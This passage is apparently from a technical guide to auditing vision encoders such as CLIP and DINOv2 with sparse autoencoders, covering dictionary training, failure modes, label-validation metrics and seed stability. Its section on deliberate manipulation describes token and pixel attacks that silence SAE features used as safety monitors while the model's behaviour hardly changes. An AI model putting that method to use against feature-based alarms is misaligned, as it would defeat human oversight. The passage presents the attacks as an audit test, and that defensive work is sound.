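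Later results make that advice less convincing. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, reconstructed 91% of the variance of CLIP patch tokens with 12 active features. Joseph and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, with 64, reached only 68% to 83%. Benou and Riklin Raviv used a version of CLIP with smaller patches, a single layer and a different training recipe, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference. Still, together with Fel and colleagues' 8 features per DINOv2 token, it suggests that vision encoders don't inherently require hundreds of active features. The count also depends on how accurate the reconstruction has to be. Joseph and colleagues' dictionaries with 57 and 598 active features, trained on the same layer, explained 89% and 99% of the variance respectively.

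An auditor should choose k by training with several values, plotting the explained variance on held-out images, and finding the elbow, where further features add little. Copying k from language models or assuming that vision needs hundreds is unreliable. Benou and Riklin Raviv found the elbow at 12 to 16 features for patch tokens and 32 to 64 for the whole-image embedding. Each layer and token type needs its own plot. The elbow can still be too low for a safety question, because a cue such as a distant warning sign accounts for very little variance. If such a cue matters, the auditor can train one simple classifier to detect it in the original vectors and another to detect it in the reconstructions, then raise k if the second does clearly worse.

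### Keeping directions close to real activations

In an ordinary SAE, a dictionary direction can point anywhere, even where no image ever leads. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can also end with quite different dictionaries. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tackle both problems by building each direction out of real activations:

d(j) = Σ w(j, i) m(i), with every w(j, i) ≥ 0 and Σ w(j, i) = 1

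Here m(i) are typical activations, and each direction d(j) is an average of them with weights w, such as 50% of one, 30% of another and 20% of a third. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the activations. Using every activation would take too much computation, so the method groups them with k-means clustering and uses the cluster centres. This averaging removes the most extreme activations and makes the hull too small, so a relaxed version adds a small correction to each direction, which can move it slightly outside the hull. The constraint works with TopK or any other sparsity rule.

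Fel and colleagues measured stability by pairing the directions from two runs as well as possible and averaging the cosines of the pairs. On DINOv2, with 2,000 features, they got these results:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability between runs |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| Convex NMF (an older method) | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal, with TopK | 89.3% | 0.93 |

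The archetypal version achieved most of the possible gain in stability with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Some of that gain may come from how the dictionary is initialized. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts as one of the cluster centres, so runs that share a set of centres would start with the same dictionary. A stable dictionary can still describe the encoder badly.

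Another of their tests addresses that worry. They made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether some feature fired exactly when a given object was present. For DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 94% and TopK 81%. The difference is larger than it looks, since a feature that never fires would score 80% on a set of 20 objects.

The DINOv2 dictionary with 32,000 features is archetypal and uses 128,000 cluster centres. If stored in full, it would have about 4.1 billion mixing weights, while 32,000 unconstrained directions would need only 25 million numbers. The stability is probably worth some of those extra weights in an audit that someone else must be able to repeat.

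### Linking patches to the whole image

A patch dictionary may contain "wheel" and a whole-image dictionary "street", with nothing to connect them. Benou and Riklin Raviv's local-global design trains both and adds a sparse table of links, which they call a bridge. For CLIP, they used 8,192 patch features with 12 active per patch and 2,048 image features with 64 active. The bridge estimates the image features from the patch features:

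estimated image features = ReLU(C × average patch features + offset)

Each entry in C is the contribution of one patch feature to one image feature. No entry can be negative, and training leaves about 99.5% of them at zero, so each image feature links to around 40 patch features on average. The two SAEs first train separately, then stay fixed while the bridge trains, so that it doesn't have to match features that are still changing. Finally, training alternates between the patch SAE and the bridge. All of this ran on one 48 GB graphics card.

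Benou and Riklin Raviv tested the links on a dataset that lists the parts of 11 kinds of object, such as the head, wing and tail of a bird. The BatchTopK version reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false links) of 0.89, while counting which features occur together gave 0.71. With DINOv2 the scores were 0.74 and 0.53, and the learned bridge found more of the real links but also produced more false ones.

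The bridge is useful for seeing which details usually accompany a whole-image feature, but it doesn't trace the encoder's own computation. It is trained on patch and image features that the encoder has already produced, and it contains nothing about the attention heads that moved the information. When Benou and Riklin Raviv suppress a patch feature, the change passes through the bridge to a classifier trained on SAE features, so the experiment provides little evidence about what CLIP itself would do.

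### Checking the reconstruction

The usual measure is the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation. Because R² adds up squared lengths, a few unusually long vectors can dominate it, and CLIP has some patch tokens of this kind. The auditor should therefore compute it by layer and token type and look at the worst tokens as well as the average.

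A more direct test puts x̂ in place of x, runs the remaining layers and measures how much the classification loss rises. Researchers often report the result as a percentage:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with x̂) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss with zeros" is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. This percentage can make a poor dictionary look good. In one of Joseph and colleagues' CLIP layers, using zeros raises the loss from 3.4 to 16.3, so a reconstruction with a loss of 4.5 scores 91%. Yet a rise of 1.1 means that the probability of the right class falls to about a third of its original value on average. Some Prisma dictionaries score above 100% because the reconstruction slightly lowers the loss. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise. But one of these dictionaries, at CLIP's last layer, explains only 84% of the variance. A good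 loss on ImageNet classes shows that the dictionary kept the information needed to distinguish those classes, which may not include what an auditor is looking for.

### How dictionaries fail

Dead features are the easiest failure to see, since they never fire on any image in a large set. If only 3% of a dictionary's 49,152 features are alive, it has about 1,500 working features. Olson and colleagues raise the sparsity penalty gradually at the start of training to avoid dead features. Joseph and colleagues use "ghost gradients", an extra loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the others missed. If most features remain dead, the dictionary is probably too large for the variety in the data.

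Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. "Bird" might become "gull", "duck on water" and "small brown bird on a branch". The narrow features can be useful, but they make single-feature tests misleading. An auditor who switches off one of many features for printed text may see no change and wrongly conclude that the encoder ignores text. Joseph and colleagues switched off 495 features at once in their defence against typographic attacks. An auditor can detect splitting by comparing dictionaries of different sizes, or by finding groups of features that have similar directions and activate on similar images.

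Feature absorption, which is harder to notice, occurs when a general feature fails to fire on some clear examples because a more specific feature fires instead. Suppose "person" and "hospital scrubs" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and an image contains both at strength 1. Two separate features give an L1 penalty of 2. A single combined feature of length 1, pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41, and uses one active feature instead of two. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and "person" doesn't fire for staff in scrubs. Someone who relied on the "person" feature to check whether a robot detects people could wrongly conclude that it misses these staff.

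To catch absorption, the auditor can train a simple classifier for "person" on the original activations and look at the images where the classifier fires but the "person" feature doesn't. Matryoshka training should reduce absorption, because an early "person" feature has to help reconstruct people in scrubs without any later, more specific feature.

Finally, some information stays outside the dictionary, in the error x − x̂. When Stevens and colleagues edit a feature, they compute this error before the edit and add it back afterwards, so that any change in the output comes from the edit and not from poor reconstruction. But whatever the error contains then still reaches the output. If part of the encoder's response to written words lies in the error, switching off every text feature in the dictionary will leave that part working. The auditor can test for this by training a classifier to detect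 written words from the error alone. If the classifier succeeds, the dictionary's list of text features is incomplete.

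## Checking that a feature means what its label says

Features in a trained dictionary start without labels, so someone has to work out what each one responds to and name it. In one dictionary discussed below, feature 2,174 fires on branches and feature 9,948 on water. A label is a guess about the encoder, and a wrong guess can do harm. An auditor may trust a "person" feature that really responds to hospital scrubs, or switch off a "printed text" feature that mostly responds to white rectangles. Checks on labels vary greatly in strength. The weakest compare a feature's top images with one another, and the strongest change the image or the feature and measure the result.

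### Where labels come from

Most labels start with top-activating images, the ones on which a feature fires most strongly, and the auditor looks for what they share. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version that starts from part of a single image. The user highlights some patches, and the software adds up each feature's strength over those patches, picks the strongest few features and retrieves the images that activate them most.

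A feature's top images show only its strongest activations. A feature that responds strongly to fire engines and weakly to anything red will look like a "fire engine" feature unless the auditor also samples images from the middle of its range. Different features can also have similar top images. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) separates such features by moving the patch vectors along a feature's direction and using a decoder to turn the result into an image. In its example, one feature controls whether a pattern is present and another controls how dense it is. However, the decoder is a trained network, so it may add details of its own.

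The patches where a feature is most active can also mislead, because attention moves information between patches. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) traced CLIP features back to the image patches that caused them to fire, which were often not the patches where the features were most active. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better label. Inserting the patches chosen by this method into images restored or suppressed features more effectively than inserting the most active patches.

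Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, found a related difference among CLIP's features. The features they call local respond consistently when the image changes slightly in space, while the ones they call global shift unpredictably. The auditor can probably learn little about what a global feature responds to from a heat map of where it fires.

CLIP's text encoder offers a faster way to get labels. If a feature's direction d lies in the space that images and texts share, the auditor can compare it with the text embeddings g(w) of a long word list:

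label = argmax over words w of cos(d, g(w))

This takes little computation even for a large dictionary. But as in zero-shot classification, the argmax returns a word even if the list contains no good one. The method also does not work for directions from DINOv2 or from CLIP's middle layers, which lie outside the shared space.

A language model can also write the labels. One model describes the images in words, and another reads the descriptions and proposes what they have in common. This works for any encoder, but the label can only contain what the descriptions mention.

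An auditor who already knows which concepts matter can name them before training. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to decide whether each named concept is in an image and a segmentation model to mark where. One part of the autoencoder learns to predict both, and the rest learns without labels, as an ordinary SAE does. Its experiments tested face concepts on ResNet-18, an older image network. The named part's reconstruction error was about 1.4 times as high on backgrounds as on faces, whereas an earlier method's error was about equal on both. The names stay fixed, but any mistakes by the two labelling models end up in the training labels. A correct prediction also shows only that the activations contain the concept, which later layers may ignore.

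### Likeness of the top images

A feature is monosemantic if it responds to one thing. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, turn this into a score by measuring how similar the images are that activate a feature. The monosemanticity score (MS) is a weighted average over all pairs of different images n and m:

MS = Σ a(n) a(m) s(n, m) / Σ a(n) a(m)

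Here a(n) is the feature's activation on image n, rescaled from 0 to 1, and s(n, m) is the cosine similarity of the two images' embeddings in a separate encoder, usually DINOv2. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on each of two photographs of parrots and 0.5 on a photograph of a ruler. If the parrot photographs have a similarity of 0.8 with each other and 0 with the ruler photograph, the score is 0.8 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.4, compared with 0.8 without the ruler.

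To see whether people agree with the score, Pach and colleagues showed participants the top 16 images for each of two features and asked which set had images that looked more similar and more focused on the same thing. The study covered 1,000 pairs of features, with three answers for each. The majority answer matched the score for 79% of pairs. Agreement was 56%, barely above chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and it exceeded 90% when they differed by more than 0.5.

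SAE features in a large CLIP model had average scores between 0.03 and 0.23, depending on the layer and dictionary, while CLIP's own neurons averaged 0.0135. Part of this gap comes from how the score is calculated. After rescaling, a neuron has a positive value on almost every image, so its score is close to the average similarity between randomly chosen images, even if its top 16 images all show parrots. This would explain why the neurons' scores hardly differ from one another.

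The scale also depends on the encoder used to measure similarity. With CLIP, the same neurons average 0.48 and the SAE features 0.52 to 0.63. Sparsity also affects the score. In one comparison, dictionaries with a single active feature per image averaged 0.37 but explained only 31% of the variance. With 50 active features, the average fell to 0.07 and the explained variance rose to 75%. A higher score can therefore come from leaving more of the encoder's activation unexplained.

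Even a high score doesn't show what the images have in common. If a feature's top images all show ducks on lakes, the feature might respond to ducks, to water or to the combination. The score is useful for deciding which features to examine first.

### Predicting activations from the label

A good label should let someone predict where a feature fires in new images. OpenAI researchers proposed a test of this kind for language models in 2023, in which one language model explains a neuron and another uses the explanation to predict its activity. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted this autointerpretability score (AIS) to images. The procedure has five steps:

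1. Train an SAE on the encoder's patch vectors.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a vision-language model describe the texture, shapes and colours in each cell.
3. Take the ten images that activate a feature most. Give a language model the descriptions and activations for five of them, and have it name the common concept.
4. Give the language model this concept and the descriptions for the other five images and five random ones. It estimates the feature's activation in every cell.
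5. Calculate the correlation between the estimated and the real activations.

A score of 1 means the label predicts the pattern perfectly, and a score near 0 means it doesn't help. Chiaburu and colleagues tested SAEs on DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. When they shuffled the descriptions among the cells, the average score in one setting fell from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the language model was using the descriptions rather than just guessing a typical pattern.

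The evidence that the score matches human judgment is weaker. Across 14 survey images, the language model's scores correlated with human participants' scores at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The survey covered only two features, "branches" and "water".

Every SAE in the study explained at least 89% of the variance, yet the average AIS ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Chiaburu and colleagues also compared seven metrics across 27 combinations of SAE, encoder and dataset. Only three pairs of metrics correlated more than moderately, all among measures of sparsity and dictionary structure. MS and AIS did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other metric. An auditor therefore can't replace several checks with whichever metric is easiest to compute.

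The metrics might disagree less on better dictionaries. The L1 dictionaries in this study had about half of their features active at once, and the TopK ones about a fifth, compared with around 1% in the CLIP dictionaries that Joseph and colleagues trained. Dictionaries with so many active features can reconstruct well without separating concepts, which may have weakened the link between metrics. The study's third design had under 1% of its features active and generally had the highest AIS.

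A poor description of the image can also lower the AIS. Testing on random images can inflate it, because they rarely include near misses. For a "water" feature, the auditor should add images of glass, ice and blue floors, to catch a label that scored well only because nothing else in the test looked like water.

### Matching features to human annotations

Some image collections already list what each picture contains, which allows a comparison without any language model. Klotz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, checked SAE features for CLIP and DINOv2 against bird attributes in CUB and objects in COCO. A feature counts as on whenever its strength is above zero. Its match with an attribute is the F1 score:

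F1 = 2 × correct / (images where the feature fires + images with the attribute)

Suppose 100 images show a striped belly. Feature A fires on 60 images, 55 of them correctly, so its F1 is 110/160, or 0.69. Feature B fires on 40 other images, 35 of them correctly, so its F1 is 70/140, or 0.50. Neither is a convincing "striped belly" feature on its own. But if the attribute counts as detected when either feature fires, the pair fires on 100 images, 90 of them correctly, for an F1 of 180/200, or 0.90. Testing features one at a time would miss this concept, which the dictionary represents well but splits across two features.

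Klotz and colleagues call such a group a coalition and build it one feature at a time. They choose the feature that best matches the attribute, remove the images it covers, and then choose the best match for the images that remain. They stop when adding another feature no longer raises the group's F1. They recommend choosing each feature with a score that weights precision more than coverage, because later features can add images that an earlier one missed but can't remove images it wrongly included.

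In a large dictionary, some features will match an attribute by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore run the same procedure on an SAE with random weights and subtract its score. Groups of up to three features consistently scored higher than single features, but every SAE still did clearly worse than simple classifiers trained on the original CLIP vectors. If the auditor has labelled images for a concept, a classifier will usually detect it better than an SAE will.

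A feature can still match its label for the wrong reason. A "duck" feature that detects water will have a good F1 if nearly all the ducks are on lakes. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to make pairs of photographs intended to differ in one respect, such as whether a bird's belly is solid or striped. After checking for failed edits, they kept 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 everyday scenes from which they had removed one kind of object. People rejected about 10% of a sample of bird pairs that an automatic filter had accepted, so some faulty edits probably remain.

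Their Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures whether the matched features change as they should:

TAPAScore = average change in the added attribute's features − average change in the removed attribute's features

Each edit counts as +1 for a coalition if it switches the coalition on, −1 if it switches it off, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in 100 edits from solid to striped, the "striped" coalition switches on 60 times and off 10 times, while the "solid" coalition switches off 40 times and on 10 times. The averages are +0.5 and −0.3, giving a TAPAScore of 0.8. The maximum score is 2, or 1 if the edits only remove things.

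Klotz and colleagues then tested the metrics by comparing trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. Only their matching score and TAPAScore reliably distinguished the trained SAEs from these controls. TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for both controls, while MS barely changed. The untrained SAE even scored higher than the trained ones on a measure of how well an SAE preserves similarities between images.

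MS can match human judgments and still fail this test. CLIP already gives similar photographs similar vectors, so the photographs that activate a random direction tend to look alike even if the SAE has learned nothing. Klotz and colleagues also averaged MS over all features, although its designers meant it for individual ones. The result is a reason not to certify a dictionary by its average MS, but the score can still help sort individual features.

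Larger dictionaries sometimes had better matching scores but responded worse to the edits. For TopK on the bird images, matching improved up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, three of the four designs declined at the largest sizes. Matryoshka improved up to 2,048 features and then levelled off, though its scores were lower overall.

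Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but their largest dictionary had only 4,096 features and their bird dataset is small. An auditor with millions of patch vectors should repeat the edited-pair test at several sizes rather than assume that 512 or 1,024 features is generally best. The test also covers only annotated concepts, so a feature without a match may be meaningless or may represent a concept nobody annotated.

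### Effect on the output

The checks so far concern when a feature fires, but a feature can detect something correctly without affecting what the encoder does next. Joseph and colleagues tested the effect on CLIP directly. They forced one feature to a high strength on every patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is

S = Σ over words of the average squared change in probability

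If the change splits nearly all the probability equally among n words, S is about 1/n. Joseph and colleagues called a feature steerable when S exceeded 0.10, which in this simple case means fewer than ten words. In CLIP's last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features (11%) were steerable. About 100, including one for "dragon", pushed all the probability onto a single word.

In a 25% sample of each, features gave access to about 11% of the vocabulary (about 550 words), compared with 1% (about 50 words) for CLIP's own neurons. The sample contained roughly 12,000 features but only 192 neurons, so each neuron gave access to more words on average. The dictionary's advantage comes from having many more directions to choose from, which is still useful for controlling a particular concept.

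A high steerability score doesn't show that a feature's label is right. Joseph and colleagues point out that a feature promoting "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one promoting two related words. A low score may mean that the feature spreads probability over several related words, as their "apache" feature did with words such as "aircraft" and "rescue", which fit a helicopter. It may also mean that the vocabulary lacks the right word or that the feature works only together with others.

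Another problem is that the test may push features far outside the range that real images produce. Joseph and colleagues set them to 150, the point beyond which the output stopped changing. The test therefore shows what a direction can do when forced to that strength. To learn what the feature does in ordinary use, the auditor can remove it at its natural strength and compare the effect with that of removing other features of similar strength.

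### A new random seed

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features can change with the random seed (the starting point for training), so an auditor who finds a "person" feature in only one run has to ask whether it comes from the encoder or from that run. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP by comparing what the features do.

Li trained five SAEs in each setting, with different seeds, and paired each feature with the one in another SAE whose direction matched best overall. Removing the first feature changes the encoder's output by δ, and removing its partner changes it by δ′. The removal carries over if

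Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

A partner whose effect points the same way but is half as large just passes. The shares of pairs that passed were:

| Encoder and layer | Features in the SAE | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |

At the same layer of DINOv2, halving the dictionary raised the share from 41% to 70%. The low share at layer 6 may be due more to sparsity than depth, because that dictionary had 552 active features per token. Li trained every SAE on just 4,000 images, so dictionaries might repeat better with more training data.

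At layer 6, 208 of 512 feature pairs failed even though both their reading directions (which set when a feature fires) and their writing directions (what it adds to the reconstruction) had cosines above 0.7. Feature splitting explains few of the failures, since a weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE passed only slightly more often than the single partner.

Running the rest of the encoder for every removal is expensive, but Li found a cheap substitute that compares what the two features add at the layer itself:

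layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between their writing directions, ρ measures how similarly they fire across the image tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If r = 1 and c = 0.95, then ρ = 0.95 gives an error of about 0.20, which passes under a limit of 0.25. With the same r and c, ρ = 0.80 gives an error of 0.48, which fails. On the first test images, the rule with this limit gave the wrong prediction for at most 1.3% of pairs.

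Li cites Brzozowski and Chung, who traced the stability of archetypal SAEs to their initialization and to the metric used to score stability. Li also asked whether matching features keep their labels across seeds, but could label too few features from the object annotations to answer this. For now, an auditor has to repeat the labelling on a dictionary trained with a different seed.

### Random baselines

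Another precaution is to test how well a dictionary performs when it has learned very little. The most detailed comparison used language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding part of each SAE at or near random values. In one version, they kept the dictionary directions random and trained only the rest of the SAE.

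These baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on the usual tests: 0.87 versus 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 on finding single features for known concepts, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on targeted edits. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found directions the model itself uses.

One of the baselines is less random than it sounds, because its directions still have considerable room to learn. Training can move each direction as long as its cosine with its starting point stays at 0.8 or above. A direction at that limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to its start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

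Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. The experiment used no language model, so the result is a warning for vision too, where rare cues may be the ones that matter for safety.

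For vision encoders, Klotz and colleagues' untrained SAE is one such baseline. Li also trained SAEs with fixed random directions on DINOv2 and SigLIP. These left more variance unexplained than ordinary SAEs in every setting, despite having more active features, and none of the 3,200 pairs that matched a trained feature to a random one passed the removal test. But that test requires two dictionaries to agree, so a random dictionary was almost certain to fail, and the result doesn't show how convincing the random features' labels would have looked. An auditor can find out by training such a baseline on the same activations and running every labelling check on it.

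### Deliberate manipulation

If a safety monitor relies on a feature, an attacker may try to change the feature without changing much else. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3. Their attacks replaced or added a single token in a prompt, chosen to switch particular SAE features on or off or to make the whole set of active features resemble that of an unrelated text. The attacks worked in most scenarios and barely changed the language model's own activations.

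Cut-offs probably contribute to this fragility. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps the 20 strongest features, and the 20th and 21st have strengths of 0.101 and 0.100. A tiny change in the activation can swap them, so that one label replaces another on the list.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested a version of CLIP ViT-B/32 on images with small pixel changes chosen to alter the encoder's answer. An SAE was inserted at one of several layers, so that the rest of CLIP received only the SAE's reconstruction. Accuracy was 86% to 99% on the original images and 1% to 11% on the attacked ones. The SAE removed at most a little of the attack, so its features carried most of the harmful change.

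In that experiment the features changed along with CLIP's answer, which is what a faithful dictionary should do. The more worrying case for a monitor is the one in the language experiments, where the explanation changes and the model hardly does. Images may give an attacker even more room, since a 224 × 224 photograph has 150,528 colour values to adjust. An auditor can search for small pixel changes δ that

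minimise h(I + δ), while keeping f(I + δ) close to f(I)

where h is the strength of the feature, f is the encoder and I is the image. If the search can silence "person" while the encoder's vectors and the robot's behaviour stay almost the same, the feature is unsafe as an alarm, however well its label fits ordinary images.

### A recommended order of checks

It makes sense to run the easy checks on the whole dictionary and save the demanding ones for features that will support a safety claim. For a "person" feature in the hospital delivery robot, the order could be as follows.

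1. Train a second SAE with a new seed and a baseline with fixed random directions. Use the layer error to flag features that have no close partner in the second SAE. Keep a flagged feature on the list if it might matter, because the other run may simply have missed it.

2. Use MS to decide which features to look at first. Write a label from some of the top images and some weaker ones, and find out which patches cause the feature to fire.

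3. Predict the feature's activity on new images from the label alone. Include near misses, such as coats on hooks, mannequins and posters of people.

4. Compare the feature with human annotations on the robot's own footage. Allow small coalitions, and give the random baseline the same chance to find a match.

5. Edit images so that only the person appears or disappears, then change only the clothes. The feature should respond to the first edit and ignore the second.

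6. Remove the feature, or the whole coalition, at its natural strength and see whether the robot still stops. Do the same with unrelated features of similar strength.

7. If the feature will serve as an alarm, try to silence it with small changes to the image. Repeat this after any further training of the encoder, along with the earlier checks.

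## Reading an encoder trained without text

DINOv2 and DINOv3 have no text encoder to suggest names for the features in the dictionary. An auditor needs another way to search it, because 32,000 unnamed features are too many to go through image by image.

An existing catalogue of categories can help interpret some features. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges ImageNet's classes in a tree, with several breeds under "dog". Olson and colleagues searched all 40 layers of a large DINOv2 for features that fire for exactly the classes under one branch. Of 491,520 SAE features, 479 matched a branch almost perfectly, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of DINOv2's own 61,440 units. Those 479 are only about 0.1% of the SAE features. To learn about the rest, an auditor can start from a task that the encoder has to support, such as recognising objects or judging distance,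 and find out which features the task depends on.

### Ranking features with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on the encoder's frozen vectors. A linear probe computes its score for an output such as "rabbit" as the inner product of the activation x with a weight vector w, plus a constant. The SAE writes the same activation as a sum of directions d(j) with strengths h(j), plus the error e that it fails to reconstruct. Substituting this sum into the score gives

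score = w·x + constant = Σ h(j) (w·d(j)) + w·e + constant

Each feature therefore adds its strength times w·d(j), which acts as the feature's own weight in the probe. Averaging over tokens and images gives a ranking:

importance(j) = average h(j) × (w·d(j))

Fel and colleagues used this ranking in their study of DINOv2. They note that for a linear probe, several standard measures of importance reduce to the same product.

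A feature's importance depends as much on its average strength as on its weight. Suppose a "rabbit ear" feature fires at strength 4 on 10 of an image's 256 patches and has a weight of 2. Its average strength across all the patches is 0.156, so its importance is 0.31. Another feature fires at strength 1 on 200 patches and has a weight of 0.5. Its importance is 0.39, so it ranks higher, even though it adds only 0.5 to the score on each patch where it fires, compared with 8 for the ear feature.

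For the same reason, a feature that fires on one image in 10,000 will rank near the bottom even if it decides the answer for that image. An auditor looking for rare cues should therefore also examine h(j) × (w·d(j)) on individual images. The auditor should also check w·e, the part of the score that comes from the SAE's error, because the ranking omits it. The derivation holds only for linear probes, but a robot's controller is usually a deep network.

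### Evidence that lies off the object

In a November 2025 blog post, Fel and colleagues report that two features tend to dominate for each ImageNet class. One fires on the object. The other, which they call an "Elsewhere" feature, fires almost everywhere except on the object. In a photograph of a rabbit on grass, for example, it fires on the grass but not on the rabbit.

Someone looking at a heat map of this feature would probably label it "grass" or "background". To test that, Fel and colleagues covered random parts of the image, using 8,000 passes through the network for each explanation, and measured the feature's strength each time:

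influence(i) = average strength over all masks that leave pixel i visible

The most influential pixels were on the animal. Without the rabbit, the feature disappears even though the grass is still there.

Fel and colleagues describe this as a learned negation: "not the object, but the object exists". In the conference version, they are more cautious and allow that the feature may simply be evidence for the object that DINOv2 stores away from it. The dictionary could also be responsible. Their SAE allows only about eight active features per token. If a specific "rabbit" feature already fires on the rabbit's patches, training can free a slot by keeping a more general "there is a rabbit in this image" feature inactive there. This would be feature absorption, and DINOv2 itself wouldn't have to compute any negation. An auditor could compare the Elsewhere direction with the original vectors on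 and off the rabbit. If it matches about as well on the rabbit as off it, the feature's absence on the rabbit probably comes from the dictionary.

On any of these readings, evidence for an object can lie in patches that don't show it. Suppose a hospital robot's "person" score depends mostly on patches of empty floor. A heat map would suggest a shortcut, such as recognising corridors where people usually walk. Self-supervised encoders can learn shortcuts, but the heat map can't show whether this is one. To find out, the auditor should edit the person out of the picture and leave the floor unchanged. If the score collapses, the floor patches were carrying information about the person.

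Deleting the patch tokens that cover a person may not remove the person from the robot's input, because attention may already have copied information about the person to other patches. A test of how the robot behaves when it can't see someone has to change the image before it enters the encoder.

### Boundaries, depth cues and lighting

For segmentation (labelling every part of an image), Fel and colleagues used a probe trained on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with labelled regions. The 50 most important features all fired along edges, such as the outline of an animal's ears, the side of a tower or the spines of a sea urchin. Their directions also lay close together. The conference abstract says that segmentation relies "exclusively" on boundary detectors, but the top 50 features can't establish that, because thousands of weaker features may also contribute. An auditor can still use the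 result to choose test images. If a robot needs to separate a person from a wall, the images should include people whose clothes match the wall, and the auditor should check whether the boundary features still fire.

Depth estimation used different features. Fel and colleagues trained a probe on NYU Depth, a set of images with measured distances, then altered images in five ways and recorded how the 100 most important features responded. The features fell into three main families:

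| Family | What its features respond to | Edits that affect it most |
|---|---|---|
| Projective geometry | lines that converge in the distance | warping, high-pass filtering |
| Shadows | cast shadows and soft changes in light | median filtering |
| Texture | changes between fine and coarse detail | blurring, median filtering |

People use similar cues to judge distance with one eye, and DINOv2 learned them without depth measurements in its training. However, the families overlap, and many features respond to more than one cue. Median filtering affects two of the families, so it can't identify a shadow feature by itself. The families suggest conditions that might cause errors in a robot's distance estimates: flat lighting that removes shadows, a polished floor without texture, or painted lines that converge like the edges of a corridor. A separate test is needed to see whether any of these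 conditions changes the robot's movements, because its controller may weigh the cues differently from the probe.

The four register tokens carry yet another kind of information, about the picture as a whole. Fel and colleagues measured where each feature fires across 1.4 million images and found hundreds that fired only on registers. These features responded to properties such as lighting, motion blur, wide-angle distortion and artistic style. Just one feature fired only on the CLS token, and it fired there for every image.

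An auditor could use the registers to flag conditions outside the tested range, such as when a camera starts to produce blurred images. But many systems pass on only the patch tokens, so the controller may never receive the registers. It may still receive information about the blur, since patch tokens may represent it in some other way.

### Does DINOv2 fit the linear picture?

All these findings rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which Fel and colleagues had reservations about based on several measurements. To see whether the dictionary's directions are nearly perpendicular, they compared them with a set of random directions and with a set of 32,000 directions that a computer had spread as widely as it could in 768 dimensions. In the second set, no two directions had a cosine above 0.066 in absolute value, so even the closest lines were about 86 degrees apart.

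DINOv2's dictionary was less spread out than either. It had more pairs with large cosines, and its directions were concentrated in fewer dimensions. Features that served the same task were also more alike than randomly chosen ones. But features that fired together didn't generally point the same way. The correlation between joint firing and similarity of direction was 0.28, so joint firing accounts for only about 8% of the variation in similarity.

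Some of this may come from the dictionary rather than the encoder. The archetypal SAE builds its directions from averages of real activations, so its directions will tend to cluster where the activations do. Fel and colleagues point out that an SAE can reduce its error by placing more directions where activations vary most. They also found pairs of nearly opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and another for black shirts. These pairs are weak evidence against a linear account, because an SAE's strengths can't be negative, so it needs two opposite directions to describe one axis.

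The hypothesis also requires features to be sparse, and at least a few are not. Three features fired across the whole dataset, and they indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.

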